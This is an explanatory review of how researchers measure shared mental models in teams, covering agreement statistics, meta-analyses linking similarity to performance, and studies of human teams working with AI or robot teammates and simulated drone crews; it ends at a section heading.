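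In larger teams, researchers usually average the score over all pairs of members. In a three-person team, an average of .43 could mean that everyone agrees moderately, or that two members agree at .90 and the third agrees with each of them at only .20. To measure accuracy instead of similarity, researchers use the same formulas to compare each member's network with an expert's.

### What different methods capture

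Paired ratings show how a person organises knowledge, but they don't show what the person wants or would do. The pilot and the officer could both rate fuel and speed as closely related, since flying fast burns fuel, and still disagree about whether to hurry. The main methods differ in this respect:

| Method | What each member does | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Paired ratings | Rates how closely two concepts are related | Structure |
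| Concept map | Arranges given concepts in a hierarchy or sequence | Structure, sometimes including the expected order of actions |
| Card sort | Sorts concepts or incidents into piles | Structure, more coarsely |
| Priority ranking | Ranks considerations, or divides 100 points among them | Priorities |
| Questionnaire | Marks agreement with statements on a scale | Beliefs, or priorities if the statements are about them, but not structure |
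| Situational judgment test | Reads a scenario and chooses a response | Intended actions |

The researcher supplies the content in all of these methods. In cognitive mapping, researchers instead code what team members say or write in their own words, which takes much longer.

In a card sort, people group cards into categories that they make up themselves (an open sort) or that the researcher provides (a closed sort). *Applying after-action reviews to child and family teams* is a plan for a child welfare study that would use card sorting to compare team members' views of roles, responsibilities and goals.

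Forced choices can make people appear to disagree when they don't. In *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members*, Nakarada-Kordic and colleagues had nurses, anaesthetists and surgeons put the tasks of an operation in order and assign each task to one group. They acknowledge that some of the disagreements they found may have concerned tasks for which two groups were jointly responsible, which participants had no way to indicate. *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements* adapted the instrument for trauma teams, with 26 questions about who is responsible for what. It scored how similar the answers were within each team, because a high average would not show that members had the same person in mind.

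### Scoring priorities

If the pilot and the officer each rank five considerations, Spearman's rank correlation gives their agreement. Here d is the difference between the two ranks of one consideration, and n is the number of considerations:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose their rankings match except that the officer swaps two neighbouring items. Two of the rank differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = .90. This value is the same whether the officer swaps the top two items or the bottom two, but swapping survival and the target at the top would change many more decisions than swapping the two least important items. Dividing 100 points among the considerations shows more than ranking them, because it also records how much more important one is than another.

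When members rate importance on a scale, researchers often use within-group agreement:

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

The variance of the members' ratings is s². If people picked every point on the scale equally often, the variance would be σ², which equals (A² − 1)/12 for a scale with A points, or 2 for a five-point scale. If the pilot rates fuel 4 and the officer rates it 5, s² is .5 and r_wg is .75. If they rate it 3 and 5, s² is 2 and r_wg is 0.

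Real people don't use all points on a scale equally. If the two members of a crew rate the importance of survival, the target and fuel, both may well answer 5 every time. They would agree perfectly, but their ratings wouldn't show what they would give up first. James, Demaree and Wolf, who developed the index, addressed part of this problem in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*. They proposed corrections for people's tendency to give generous or socially desirable answers, which makes agreement look higher than it is. But no correction can show how people would trade one goal against another if the ratings never required them to choose. To measure that, researchers need a ranking, a division of points, or the regression weights from a series of actual judgments.

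### Scoring actions

A situational judgment test can measure agreement about what to do if members separately choose what the team should do. For example, the pilot and the officer could each read 20 scenarios and choose between turning back and pressing on.

| | Officer: turn back | Officer: press on |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: turn back | 6 | 2 |
| Pilot: press on | 4 | 8 |

They agree on 14 of the 20, or 70%. But some of this agreement would arise by chance. The pilot turns back in 40% of scenarios and the officer in 50%, so if their choices were unrelated they would still agree in (.4 × .5) + (.6 × .5), or 50%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

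κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (.70 − .50) / (1 − .50) = .40

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one choice is rare. If the pilot and the officer both press on in 18 of 20 scenarios, and each turns back alone in one of the other two, they agree 90% of the time. But chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is about −.05. Gwet (2008) sets out several alternatives, including the G-index, which sets chance agreement at 1 divided by the number of options and gives .80 for the same answers. Kappa is low because the two never turned back in the same scenario, even though they mostly agreed to press on, which keeps the G-index high. Publishing the full table of choices alongside either figure is safest.

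The result also depends on the scenarios. Almost any crew will show high agreement when the choices are easy, while options that are almost equally good will produce disagreements that have little effect on the outcome. Researchers can allow for this by also scoring how much the team would lose from each mismatch.

Agreement about what to do doesn't establish that the members' own actions will fit together. To check that, researchers have to watch the team at work or in a simulator. They might count how often the officer switches the jammer on before the pilot turns, and measure how late it is the other times. They can also score how well the crew passes on information. If the officer learns 12 facts that the pilot needs and passes on 9, 6 of them without being asked, the crew scores 75% for passing information and 50% for anticipating the need. Studies of drone crews rely heavily on such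 measures.

One crew could have all the scores in these examples: .93 for concept ratings, .60 for networks, .90 for priorities and .40 for choices, with the jammer late in three attacks out of ten. The .90 is a rank correlation and the .40 is a kappa. They are on different scales and come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that the crew agrees much more about what matters than about what to do.

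A fairer comparison would use the same scenarios and the same index for priorities and actions. In each scenario, the crew members could say whether survival or the target matters more, and then choose whether to turn back. If each member named survival in half of 20 scenarios and their answers matched in 18, kappa for priorities would be .80, compared with .40 for actions. Repeating a few scenarios would show how much of the gap comes from members choosing inconsistently.

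### Feeling aligned

A much quicker method is to ask people whether they share an understanding. In *Coordinating Mechanisms Are More Important Than Team Processes*, ambulance crews and emergency dispatchers in Bergen, Norway, put a mark on a line to show how far they had created a shared understanding of a mission. The single question covered aims, situations, priorities and needs, so a team that agreed on priorities but misread the situation could not report the two separately.

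van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale*, developed a longer questionnaire that works for any kind of team. They collected items from earlier studies, reworded them into a list of 314, and used expert reviews and surveys to cut the list to 20. Each item begins "Team members have a similar understanding about…", and people respond on a seven-point scale. There are four items for each of five factors:

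- Equipment, such as the tools the team needs.
- Execution, such as how best to perform the tasks.
- Interaction, such as how to communicate.
- Composition, such as each other's strengths and weaknesses.
- Timing, such as deadlines and how fast to work.

The items are consistent with one another (reliability was .94). In 100 workplace teams, agreement between members averaged .98, but this figure is less impressive than it looks. The version of r_wg for several items rises with the number of items:

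r_wg(J) = J·a / (J·a + 1 − a)

Here J is the number of items and a is the average agreement on a single item. With 20 items, an a of .71 is enough to give .98. Differences between teams accounted for about 27% of the variation in people's overall scores, and most of the rest was between members of the same team. None of the 20 items is about goals or priorities, so the scale can't be used to measure agreement about priorities.

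The main objection is that people can be wrong about what they share. Two crew members who both think they know what to do when a missile appears will give high ratings even if one means to turn left and the other right. van Rensburg and colleagues accept that the scale can falsely indicate sharing. They argue that perceptions matter anyway, because a team that doesn't realise it has a shared understanding can't use it. This fits the idea of common ground, which requires partners to know that they agree. It is also a reason to measure perceived sharing alongside actual sharing, as is the risk that members who wrongly believe they agree will be less likely to check.

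*Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides data that show how perceived alignment and results can differ. Communicating by text, 25 pairs of people did the Map Task, in which a guide describes a route and a follower, who can't see it, draws it on a similar map. The guide could watch the drawing take shape in 13 pairs but not in the other 12.

The system stopped participants a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through to ask what they were thinking. Afterwards they reviewed their own actions, using screenshots and these earlier answers as reminders. For each action they labelled the state of the team's goal, what their partner seemed to intend, and their own reasoning. They labelled 2,987 actions in total, including messages, strokes and erasures.

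Pairs felt more aligned when the guide could see the drawing. In the larger part of the data, which Chen and colleagues used to train models, participants labelled their partner as "understood and aligned" for about 66% of actions when the drawing was visible and 49% when it was not. But the finished routes were about equally accurate, at .65 with a visible drawing and .67 without. With so few pairs, a modest benefit to accuracy could have gone unnoticed. The pairs who felt more aligned may also have understood each other better without drawing more accurately.

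Chen and colleagues also tested whether these labels help a language model predict what a person will do next. GPT-5.5 correctly predicted the type of a follower's next action 56% of the time when the drawing was visible and 59% when it was not. Giving it the follower's own labels for goal, partner and reasoning raised each figure by only two percentage points. The labels are broad (for example, "executing agreed plan") and people assigned most of them from memory, so a more detailed record might help more. Still, knowing that a follower feels aligned and is carrying out the plan does little to help predict whether they will send a message or draw a stroke next.

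### When one member is a machine

Researchers can sometimes find a machine's model in its code. In *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), people worked with a simulated robot. The researchers had partly written by hand the robot's rules for choosing and changing its destination, and could read its intention from the program, but they had to ask participants for theirs. Participants clicked on the place they were heading for and corrected any mistakes while watching a replay.

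Researchers can also give a language model the same rating task or scenarios as its human partner, as long as they check its answers against what it does. They can measure the human's mental model of the machine too. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how many a human or AI partner had got right.

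Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains scores by the test-taker's ability and the questions' difficulty. Applied to estimates, it measures how able people think their partner is. On average, people who received no feedback put the AI 3.0 points above themselves and another person only 0.8 points above, although the researchers had matched the AI and human partners for accuracy. A questionnaire about whether the team "understands each other's abilities" would probably have missed this error.

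When neither code nor answers are available, an observer can infer what each member has in mind from their actions. Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, used Bayes' rule to do this for simulated surgical teams. For each member, the probability of an idea x, given what that member has done, is proportional to

P(x) × P(action 1 | situation 1, x) × P(action 2 | situation 2, x) × …

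In one task, a scrub nurse asks a circulating nurse to fetch either sutures, kept in a cabinet in the operating room, or a scalpel, kept next door. The observer doesn't know which item the scrub nurse asked for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both items are equally likely at first, and that the circulating nurse takes two steps towards the cabinet. Someone fetching sutures would take each such step with probability .8, and someone fetching a scalpel with probability .3. The weight for sutures is then .5 × .8² = .32 and the weight for the scalpel is .5 × .3² = .045, so the chance that the circulating nurse has sutures in mind is .32 / (.32 + .045), or about 88%.

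A scalpel has just fallen on the floor, so the observer is 90% sure that the scrub nurse wants a scalpel. The chance that the two have different items in mind is (.88 × .90) + (.12 × .10), or about 80%. Seo and colleagues' program simply takes the most likely idea for each member and reports a misalignment if the two differ.

Seo and colleagues tested the program on 300 simulated sequences of another task, in which a trainee anaesthetist has to give a drug gradually but may wrongly intend to give it all at once. The trainee had the wrong intention in 155 sequences, and the program detected it in 119 of them (77%) before the drug was due. The program's overall accuracy was 66%, which implies that it raised a false alarm in about 65 of the 145 sequences where nothing was wrong. Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less important when lives are at stake, but a surgical team that heard them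 in almost half of its normal operations might start ignoring them.

The test was also easier than real life. The program had an exact model of how the simulated staff would behave under each idea, because the researchers had generated the data with the same rules. It also treated the members' ideas as independent, whereas people who have just spoken to each other are more likely to agree.

The 2025 system learned people's behaviour from data instead. Forty people provided 160 recorded attempts at each of two computer tasks. In one, a person and the robot carried heavy boxes that neither could lift alone. In the other, they rescued flood victims, and splitting up sometimes worked better. The system inferred what each partner intended and estimated how well the team would do if both carried on. It interrupted with a suggestion only if the best joint plan would improve the expected result by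 more than a set margin.

The 2021 program counted any difference between members' ideas as a misalignment. The newer one can accept different intentions if they work well together, so it is closer to a measure of compatible action. In a randomised trial with 60 new participants, coached teams averaged 90.8 points on the box task, against 78.6 for the others. In the flood task, they rescued an average of 6.1 of 7 victims, against 5.3. These gains suggest that the inferences were useful, although part of the benefit may have come from receiving a good plan, whether or not the partners had been misaligned.

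Teams made up entirely of AI agents allow even more direct scoring. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication to Completion*, simulated software teams and gave every agent an "alignment factor" between .01 and 1 for its understanding of each task. The simulation raised the score whenever an agent received useful information, and multiplied the agent's hours of work by the score to get its progress. The simulation can't show that understanding helps a team, because the researchers built that assumption into it. The score is closer to a measure of accuracy than of similarity, since it rates each agent's understanding of the task against the facts. On complex tasks, agents that communicated freely reached a higher average score than agents that weighed whether each message was worth sending (.65 against .55). They were still less efficient, because they spent about twice as long communicating.

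### Finding mismatches in conversation

One overall similarity score doesn't show what a team has misunderstood. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, tried to sort misunderstandings into types by analysing what teammates said. Twenty pairs of people played a video game with four levels of eight minutes each. Both players stood on the same tower. The spotter had written descriptions of the targets but couldn't see far, and the photographer had strong binoculars but no descriptions. A language model transcribed their speech, and human annotators checked the transcripts. Another model then tracked what each player appeared to believe and looked for four kinds of discrepancy:

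- Contradiction: one player believes something and the other believes the opposite.
- Omission: one player's model lacks something that the other believes.
- False belief: a player believes something that the known facts contradict.
- Unsupported belief: a player believes something that neither the facts nor the partner can confirm or refute.

The model found 1,447 discrepancies, about 18 per pair in each level. Omissions were by far the most common type. Many pairs had fewer contradictions by the last level, but omissions changed little, which suggests players found it easier to settle open disagreements than to notice what they had failed to mention.

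Kowalyshyn and Scheutz then used each pair's average over the first three levels to predict its total in the fourth, and the predictions correlated with the actual totals at .56. They caution that the correlation may only reflect stable differences between teams. For example, a pair that talks a lot might have a high count in every level. In that case, the correlation would help identify such pairs early, but it would not show that one misunderstanding leads to the next.

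There is little evidence that these counts matter for performance. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz compared how well two teams identified targets. The team with fewer discrepancies scored 8 out of 19 and the other scored 5, but two teams are too few to establish a general relationship.

Omissions are also hard to interpret, because a gap between two members' models may be a sensible division of labour. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz recognise that teams can tolerate omissions when members can share knowledge on demand. But they infer what members know largely from what those members say, so a crew that coordinates well with little talk could appear to have many omissions.

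## Do teams with more similar mental models perform better?

On average they do, at least when every member is human. Across many studies, the correlation between the similarity of members' mental models and team performance is about .3. Of two teams picked at random, the one whose members had more similar mental models would perform better about 60% of the time.

It is less clear why teams with more similar mental models perform better. In theory, similar models help members coordinate, and good coordination improves the result. Some studies of flight crews and soldiers fit this account, but pooled results suggest that coordination, as researchers usually measure it, explains only a small part of the relationship between similarity and performance.

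### Pairs in a flight simulator

In the best-known study, *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, John Mathieu and colleagues had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly a series of combat missions on a personal computer. Each student gave paired ratings for both the task and the team. Pairs with more similar models of either kind later coordinated, cooperated and communicated better, and pairs that did these things better also performed better.

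Mathieu and colleagues concluded that team process fully mediated the relationship between mental model similarity and performance, meaning that similar models improved performance only by improving process. Under full mediation, the correlation between similarity and performance should equal the product of the other two correlations. For example, if similarity correlates with process at .3, and process with performance at .5, then similarity should correlate with performance at .3 × .5 = .15.

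Lim and Klein (2006) note in *Team mental models and team performance* that this study found no statistically significant direct relationship between similarity and performance. The 23-study meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus lists the study's correlation as .14, which is hard to detect with only 56 pairs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −.13 to .39, so the study alone can't show whether similarity helps a little, a lot or not at all.

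In 2005, Mathieu and colleagues published a follow-up with 70 pairs in a similar simulator. This time they also measured each model's quality by comparing it with experts' models. Experts with different models can all be good at the job, so they allowed for more than one good model.

The results only partly matched the earlier ones. According to Lim and Klein, pairs with similar task models again worked together better and performed better, but neither having similar team models nor the quality of either model made a reliable difference on its own. Pairs did best when their team models were similar and of high quality.

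### Soldiers and air traffic controllers

Student teams that meet for a few hours to play a simulator may not be typical of working teams. Lim and Klein studied 71 combat teams in the Singapore army, each with seven or eight soldiers and a sergeant. The army had assigned the soldiers to teams at random, and teammates spent most of their time together.

Ten weeks after the teams formed, the soldiers rated all 91 pairs among 14 statements about tasks and equipment, and all 91 pairs among another 14 about teamwork. Three army captains rated the same pairs, and their ratings served as the expert model. Three weeks later, each team spent a day in the jungle on six tasks, such as laying an ambush, securing a road junction and carrying injured comrades to a helicopter. Trained assessors rated how quickly and how well the team did each task.

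| | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Similarity of task models | .29 |
| Similarity of team models | .21 |
| Accuracy of task models | .42 |
| Accuracy of team models | .23 |

All four correlations are positive, but Lim and Klein used one-tailed tests, and the correlation of .21 would not be significant under the stricter two-tailed test. The teams also differed little in how similar their members' mental models were. On average, two soldiers in the same team had only 20% of their links in common, with a standard deviation across teams of 4 percentage points. A correlation of .29 therefore means that a team with 24% of links in common, rather than 20%, would score about 0.3 points higher on the assessors' seven-point scale.

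The statements were also quite general, such as "Team members trust each other" and one about maintaining weapons in the field. Teams with similar general ideas about teamwork and equipment tended to do better, but the study did not measure whether soldiers ranked goals alike or would have chosen the same action.

Kimberly Smith-Jentsch, John Mathieu and Kurt Kraiger (2005) came closer to that distinction in a study of air traffic control teams. They looked at controllers' knowledge of how the positions in a tower depend on one another to reach their goals, and of which strategy suits which situation. Towers were safest and most efficient when controllers' models were consistent on both. This fits the idea that a team needs to agree both on how its goals fit together and on what to do when something happens.

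### The pooled results

Single studies of 50 to 70 teams give imprecise answers, so it helps to combine them. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that similarity correlated at .33 with performance, across 19 studies and 1,363 teams, and at .22 with process, across 17 studies. They corrected both figures for random measurement error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. Before correction, the correlation with performance was .29.

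The relationship between mental model similarity and performance was fairly consistent across settings. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimated that the true correlation would lie between .22 and .44 in 80% of settings. For team process, the corresponding range was −.06 to .50, so in some settings teams with more similar models may coordinate no better than others.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also published a broader meta-analysis that year, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, which combined 65 studies of "team cognition". This term covers shared mental models and transactive memory, which is members' knowledge of who knows what. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) nearly doubled the number of studies to 128. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) then examined which kinds of team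 benefit most.

| Meta-analysis | What the figures cover | Process | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, 23 studies | Similarity | .22 (17 studies) | .33 (19 studies) |
| 2010, 65 studies | Similarity | .33 (11 studies) | .30 (28 studies) |
| 2017, 128 studies | Similarity and accuracy together | .32 (31 studies) | .39 (55 studies) |
| 2021, 107 studies | All team cognition | not covered | .35 (107 studies) |

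The performance estimates agree well, but they are not independent replications. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus co-wrote all four analyses, and each new one built on earlier data. The 2021 analysis covers 7,778 teams, and the 2017 figure for all team cognition and performance covers 7,775, so the two probably use almost the same studies.

The strength of the relationship also depends on the team. Niler and colleagues found correlations between team cognition and performance ranging from .22 to .42. The correlations were strongest in teams whose members differed in characteristics such as gender or culture (.42) and in teams that relied heavily on outsiders (.41). The researchers argue that shared knowledge matters less when something else holds a team together, such as similar backgrounds or a clear chain of command.

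### Questionnaires and networks

In their 23-study analysis, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus compared the ways researchers measured similarity. They grouped studies by how researchers questioned members (the first three rows below), whether they built Pathfinder networks from the ratings, and whether they scored similarity with an agreement index such as r_wg. A study can appear in more than one row.

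| Measure | Process | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Paired ratings | .27 (6 studies, 271 teams) | .23 (9 studies, 483 teams) |
| Concept maps or card sorts | .17 (3 studies, 208 teams) | .31 (6 studies, 411 teams) |
| Questionnaires | −.05 (5 studies, 302 teams) | .39 (6 studies, 566 teams) |
| Pathfinder networks | .31 (3 studies, 116 teams) | .31 (5 studies, 287 teams) |
| Agreement indices | −.06 (5 studies, 320 teams) | .39 (3 studies, 467 teams) |

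Measures of how members organise their knowledge predicted both process (how members work together) and performance. Questionnaires and agreement indices predicted performance slightly better but did not predict process. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus concluded that what members know or believe is related to performance, and that how they connect it is related to both performance and process.

This looks like evidence that team members can agree about what matters without coordinating their actions. When questionnaires cover beliefs or values, members who give the same answers seem to belong to more successful teams but not to coordinate any better. The pilot and wingman who both put survival first but turned opposite ways would be an extreme case. Concept maps, which sometimes include the expected order of actions, come closer to measuring agreement about what to do. Their similarity was related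 to team process, though only weakly.

The table supports only tentative conclusions. Five studies are very few, and those that used questionnaires disagreed sharply about process. Their correlations average −.05, but DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus put the 80% range at −.52 to .43. The gap between questionnaires and paired ratings is only about 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus advised against fine-grained comparisons between methods until there was more research.

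In the 65-study analysis, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that similarity correlated with process at .20 when researchers had not measured structure and at .33 when they had. The difference is in the same direction, but the lower figure is clearly above zero. That lower figure comes from only three studies.

A more serious problem is that researchers tended to use different measures for different kinds of teams. In the database of 23 studies, every study that scored similarity with Pathfinder involved soldiers or students playing fast-moving games, such as flying a helicopter gunship. Only two of the six studies that used agreement indices used battle simulations. Of the other four, two involved company executives, one involved students negotiating, and one involved students developing software.

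The difference in the table could come from the kinds of team studied rather than the measures used. Soldiers in an ambush have to act together within seconds. Executives who agree on a strategy can carry it out in their own departments with little further contact, and the company may still do well.

The 65-study analysis supports this explanation. In action teams, such as combat and sports teams, shared mental models (measured by similarity or accuracy) correlated at .33 with process and .25 with performance. In decision-making teams, such as groups of managers, the correlations were .15 and .40. The difference between the two types of team is roughly the same as the difference between networks and questionnaires.

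The two studies of executives examined "strategic consensus", or agreement on the company's strategy, which is close to agreement on priorities, but other questionnaires ask about roles or methods. The pooled figures are consistent with the idea that a team can agree on priorities without coordinating its actions, or coordinate without agreeing, but they can't establish it.

### How much does coordination explain?

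The pooled figures also allow a test of whether similarity affects performance only through team process. Similarity correlates with process at .22 in the 23-study analysis, and an earlier meta-analysis by Jeffery LePine and colleagues put the correlation between process and performance at .31. If process were the only route, similarity should correlate with performance at about .22 × .31 = .07, but the observed correlation is .33.

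Using the higher estimate for process from the 65-study analysis makes little difference. Under full mediation, the correlation would then be .33 × .31, or about .10, but the observed correlation is .30. These calculations are rough because the figures come from different sets of studies. Still, the gap is too large for full mediation to be a good general description, even if it described Mathieu's 56 pairs.

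DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They used regression to predict performance from team process and cohesion (how attached members are to the team), which together explained 11.6% of the differences in performance between teams. Adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. Their measure of team cognition includes transactive memory, so the extra 6.8 percentage points are not all due to similar mental models.

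A defender of the theory could say that researchers measure process badly, because coordination without talking is easy to miss. If a radar officer turns on the jammer just before the pilot needs it, an observer has no request or reply to count. A measure of whether the jammer came on in time might correlate much more strongly with the similarity of mental models than a count of messages would.

Much of the relationship may also have causes other than coordination. Members of successful teams may have similar models because they are all good at the job, or because success has made their views more alike.

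### Similarity as a result of success

Performing well may make a team's mental models more similar, because members have less reason to question how they work and each sees the same methods succeed. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus accept that members' knowledge and behaviour influence each other, since working together shapes what people know, which then guides how they work.

Measuring mental models before performance helps with this problem. The soldiers in Lim and Klein's study gave their ratings three weeks before the assessment, so their performance that day could not have affected the ratings. But they had already trained together for ten weeks. Teams that did well in training may have developed similar models and then kept doing well for other reasons.

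A single measurement may also be taken at an unusual moment for a team. In *Tracking individual trajectories of perceived shared mental models*, a 12-week study, some people's sense of sharing a model with their team stayed high or low throughout. For others, it rose or fell before levelling off, or rose and then fell. Two teams could therefore have the same score in week six while one team's score is rising and the other's is falling.

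The 65-study analysis gives almost the same correlation between shared mental models and performance for experiments (.31) as for other studies (.32), but such experiments usually don't isolate the effect of similarity. They assign teams to different training or leadership briefings, then correlate the similarity of the teams' resulting models with performance. Good training can make members' models more similar and also make each member more skilled, so if the trained teams win more battles, the extra skill may be the reason.

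### Skilled people think alike

Two people who have never met can have similar mental models because both are skilled. Suppose each gives ratings that correlate at .8 with an expert's, and their errors are unrelated. Their ratings will correlate with each other at .8 × .8 = .64. For two less skilled people whose ratings correlate at .5 with the expert's, the correlation is .25. The first pair will probably also perform better, simply because both members are more skilled.

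Bryan Edwards and colleagues (2006) studied pairs of students who learned to play *Space Fortress*, a demanding video game that psychologists use to study training. More able pairs developed more accurate mental models, and accuracy predicted performance better than similarity did. Accuracy, but not similarity, also explained part of the link between ability and performance.

The pooled evidence that accuracy matters more than similarity is weak. In the 65-study analysis, accuracy correlated with performance at .34 and similarity at .30, and the two confidence intervals overlap heavily. The correlations with process were .32 for accuracy and .33 for similarity.

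In Lim and Klein's data, similarity and accuracy are hard to separate because teams with similar task models also tended to have accurate ones (the correlation was .57). Taken at face value, the correlations link performance more closely to accuracy than to similarity. Holding accuracy constant reduces the correlation between similarity and performance from .29 to about .07, while holding similarity constant reduces the correlation between accuracy and performance only from .42 to about .32.

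But the teams came from three battalions with different trainers and assessors, and battalion alone accounted for 29% of the differences in performance. When Lim and Klein allowed for this, the order reversed, with a standardised weight of .32 for similarity and .19 for accuracy. The adjusted figures are probably the better guide, because some assessors may have been more generous than others. If those figures are right, having similar mental models helped teams beyond the benefit of having accurate ones.

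### When the same person rates everything

Some of the relationship may come from how researchers collect their data. A person who is pleased with a mission may say afterwards that the team understood one another, trusted one another and performed well. The three answers will be correlated even if understanding had no effect on the outcome.

The Norwegian study of ambulance crews and dispatchers, *Coordinating Mechanisms Are More Important Than Team Processes*, shows how large this effect could be. Dispatchers filled in one page after each mission, covering 80 teams. Their ratings of shared understanding correlated at .60 with their satisfaction with the team's performance. Researchers also listened to recordings of the missions and counted behaviours such as offering help and changing plans, which correlated at only .04 with the dispatchers' ratings of shared understanding.

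The counts are an imperfect check because they measure how often crews did something rather than how well, and a simple mission may need very little discussion. Even so, the dispatcher's answer about shared understanding was closely related to their other opinions and almost unrelated to what could be heard on the recordings.

Most studies in the meta-analyses do not depend on a single person's opinions in this way. Lim and Klein, for example, calculated similarity from the soldiers' separate ratings and got performance scores from outside assessors. But subjective judgments seem to strengthen the relationship. In the 65-study analysis, similarity correlated at .37 with subjective ratings of performance and at .25 with objective measures such as simulation scores. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus point out that bias is only one explanation. Objective results also depend on events outside the team's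 control, which weakens their correlation with anything the team does.

The .25 figure is probably the safer estimate of how closely similarity is related to performance. It comes from 20 studies and is too consistent to be due to chance, but it does not show that similarity causes good performance.

*Sharing time and goals in dyads* (van Rensburg, Santos and de Jong, 2023) found that perceived similarity helped explain why pairs who had worked together longer performed better. But these pairs also have more practice and know each other better, and either could improve both their performance and their sense of thinking alike, so studies of perceived similarity need to be interpreted with particular care.

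### Sharing the wrong model

If similar mental models help a team coordinate, they should also help it carry out a bad plan. Lim and Klein describe teams whose members agree on their priorities but have the wrong ones. Such a team may work together smoothly and with little conflict towards a less important goal, so an observer would rate its process highly but its performance poorly.

Similarity should help performance most when the shared model is accurate, but the evidence is mixed. In Mathieu's study of 70 pairs, the prediction held for team models, as pairs whose models were both similar and good did best. Lim and Klein expected the same result but found that similarity was just as closely related to performance in teams with less accurate models.

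One reason may be that the sample was too small, because detecting a combined effect takes many more teams than detecting a simple one. Another may be that very few teams share a badly wrong model. All the soldiers had received the same training, and similar models were usually accurate. Such a shared error may be rare in a study but still matter a great deal outside it, as when a crew wrongly agrees that a missile warning is false.

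There is also less evidence on the accuracy of mental models than on their similarity. Lim and Klein cite two earlier studies on accuracy. Accurate models were associated with better performance in the one by Michelle Marks and colleagues, but not in the one by Sheila Webber and colleagues.

### Different knowledge and common procedures

Teams may not need similar models if members know whom to ask. The 2010 analysis of 65 studies by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus seemed to support this idea. Transactive memory, which includes knowing who knows what, correlated at .62 with process and .44 with performance, compared with .29 and .32 for shared mental models. They suggested that members of a mixed team need to know their own field and where to find the rest more than they need to know the same things.

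Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues found a different pattern in the larger set of studies. Transactive memory still correlated more strongly with process than shared mental models did (.44 versus .32), but shared mental models correlated more strongly with performance (.39 versus .29). Many studies measure transactive memory with a questionnaire about how well members coordinate and how far they trust one another's knowledge, which may partly explain its strong correlation with process.

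Fighter pilots need both kinds of knowledge. *Team Performance in Air Combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2023) describes how a "flight", a small team of single-seat aircraft, makes decisions. Each pilot sees a different part of the sky, so the pilots first share what they see and work out what it means. When an event such as a missile launch triggers a decision, they look for a standard procedure that fits. If several fit and there is time, they predict how each would turn out. If none fits, they adapt one or make one up. They then carry out the chosen procedure, and the result changes the situation for the next decision.

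Pilots who fly together rely on procedures for much of the coordination that other teams get from knowing each other well. A flight, or group of aircraft, may exist for only one mission, and its pilots may never have met. They can still act together because they have all learned the same rules for formation, timing and who does what. A missile warning to one pilot can trigger a defensive procedure for the whole flight, including pilots who never saw the missile.

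Pilots who know every procedure equally well may still disagree about whether an event calls for one, and testing their mental models before take-off would not reveal that disagreement.

Mansikka and colleagues present a theoretical model and illustrate it with an accident involving two American F-16s, so they do not estimate how strongly shared knowledge affects results. They stress that in air combat, a cause and its effect may be far apart in time and space. A pilot who misunderstands a radio call early in a fight may fly correctly for several minutes before the mistake matters. Researchers who measured only similarity before the mission and success at the end would miss this, as would an observer who watched only the last few seconds.

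## What did experiments with a machine pilot in drone crews show?

Teams with more similar mental models tend to perform better, but most of the evidence comes from all-human teams. To study teams that include a machine, researchers in Mesa, Arizona, had a computer program act as the pilot in a simulated drone crew. Crews with the program scored about as well overall as crews of three human novices, but they handled each target less efficiently and their members volunteered less information.

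### The drone task

Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe the task in a report for the US Navy, which funded the work. A crew flies 40-minute missions and tries to photograph 11 or 12 targets in most of them. Each member has a different job and different information:

- The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each target.
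- The pilot controls the drone's heading, altitude and speed.
- The photographer sets the camera, takes the pictures and judges whether they are good enough.

The members can communicate only by typed message. Suppose the next target is a bridge, where the drone must stay between 2,000 and 3,000 feet. The navigator tells the pilot these limits (information). The photographer needs the drone at 2,500 feet or lower for a sharp picture, so the pilot and photographer settle on 2,400 (negotiation). Once the photographer has a good picture, they tell the others (feedback), and the pilot can move on. If the navigator's message comes late, the drone may arrive at the wrong height. If the photographer forgets to give feedback, the pilot may wait unnecessarily or leave too soon.

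The researchers turn the timing of these three events into a coordination score for each target:

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

I, N and F are the times of the information, the negotiation and the feedback. If they come at 0, 60 and 90 seconds, κ is 90/30 = 3. If the pilot and photographer settle on a height at 0 seconds and the navigator gives the limits only at 60, κ is 30/90 = .33. A score above 1 means the information came before the negotiation. A higher score is not always better, because negotiating at 85 seconds would give a κ of 18 but leave the pilot only five seconds to change height.

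### Team cognition as something a team does

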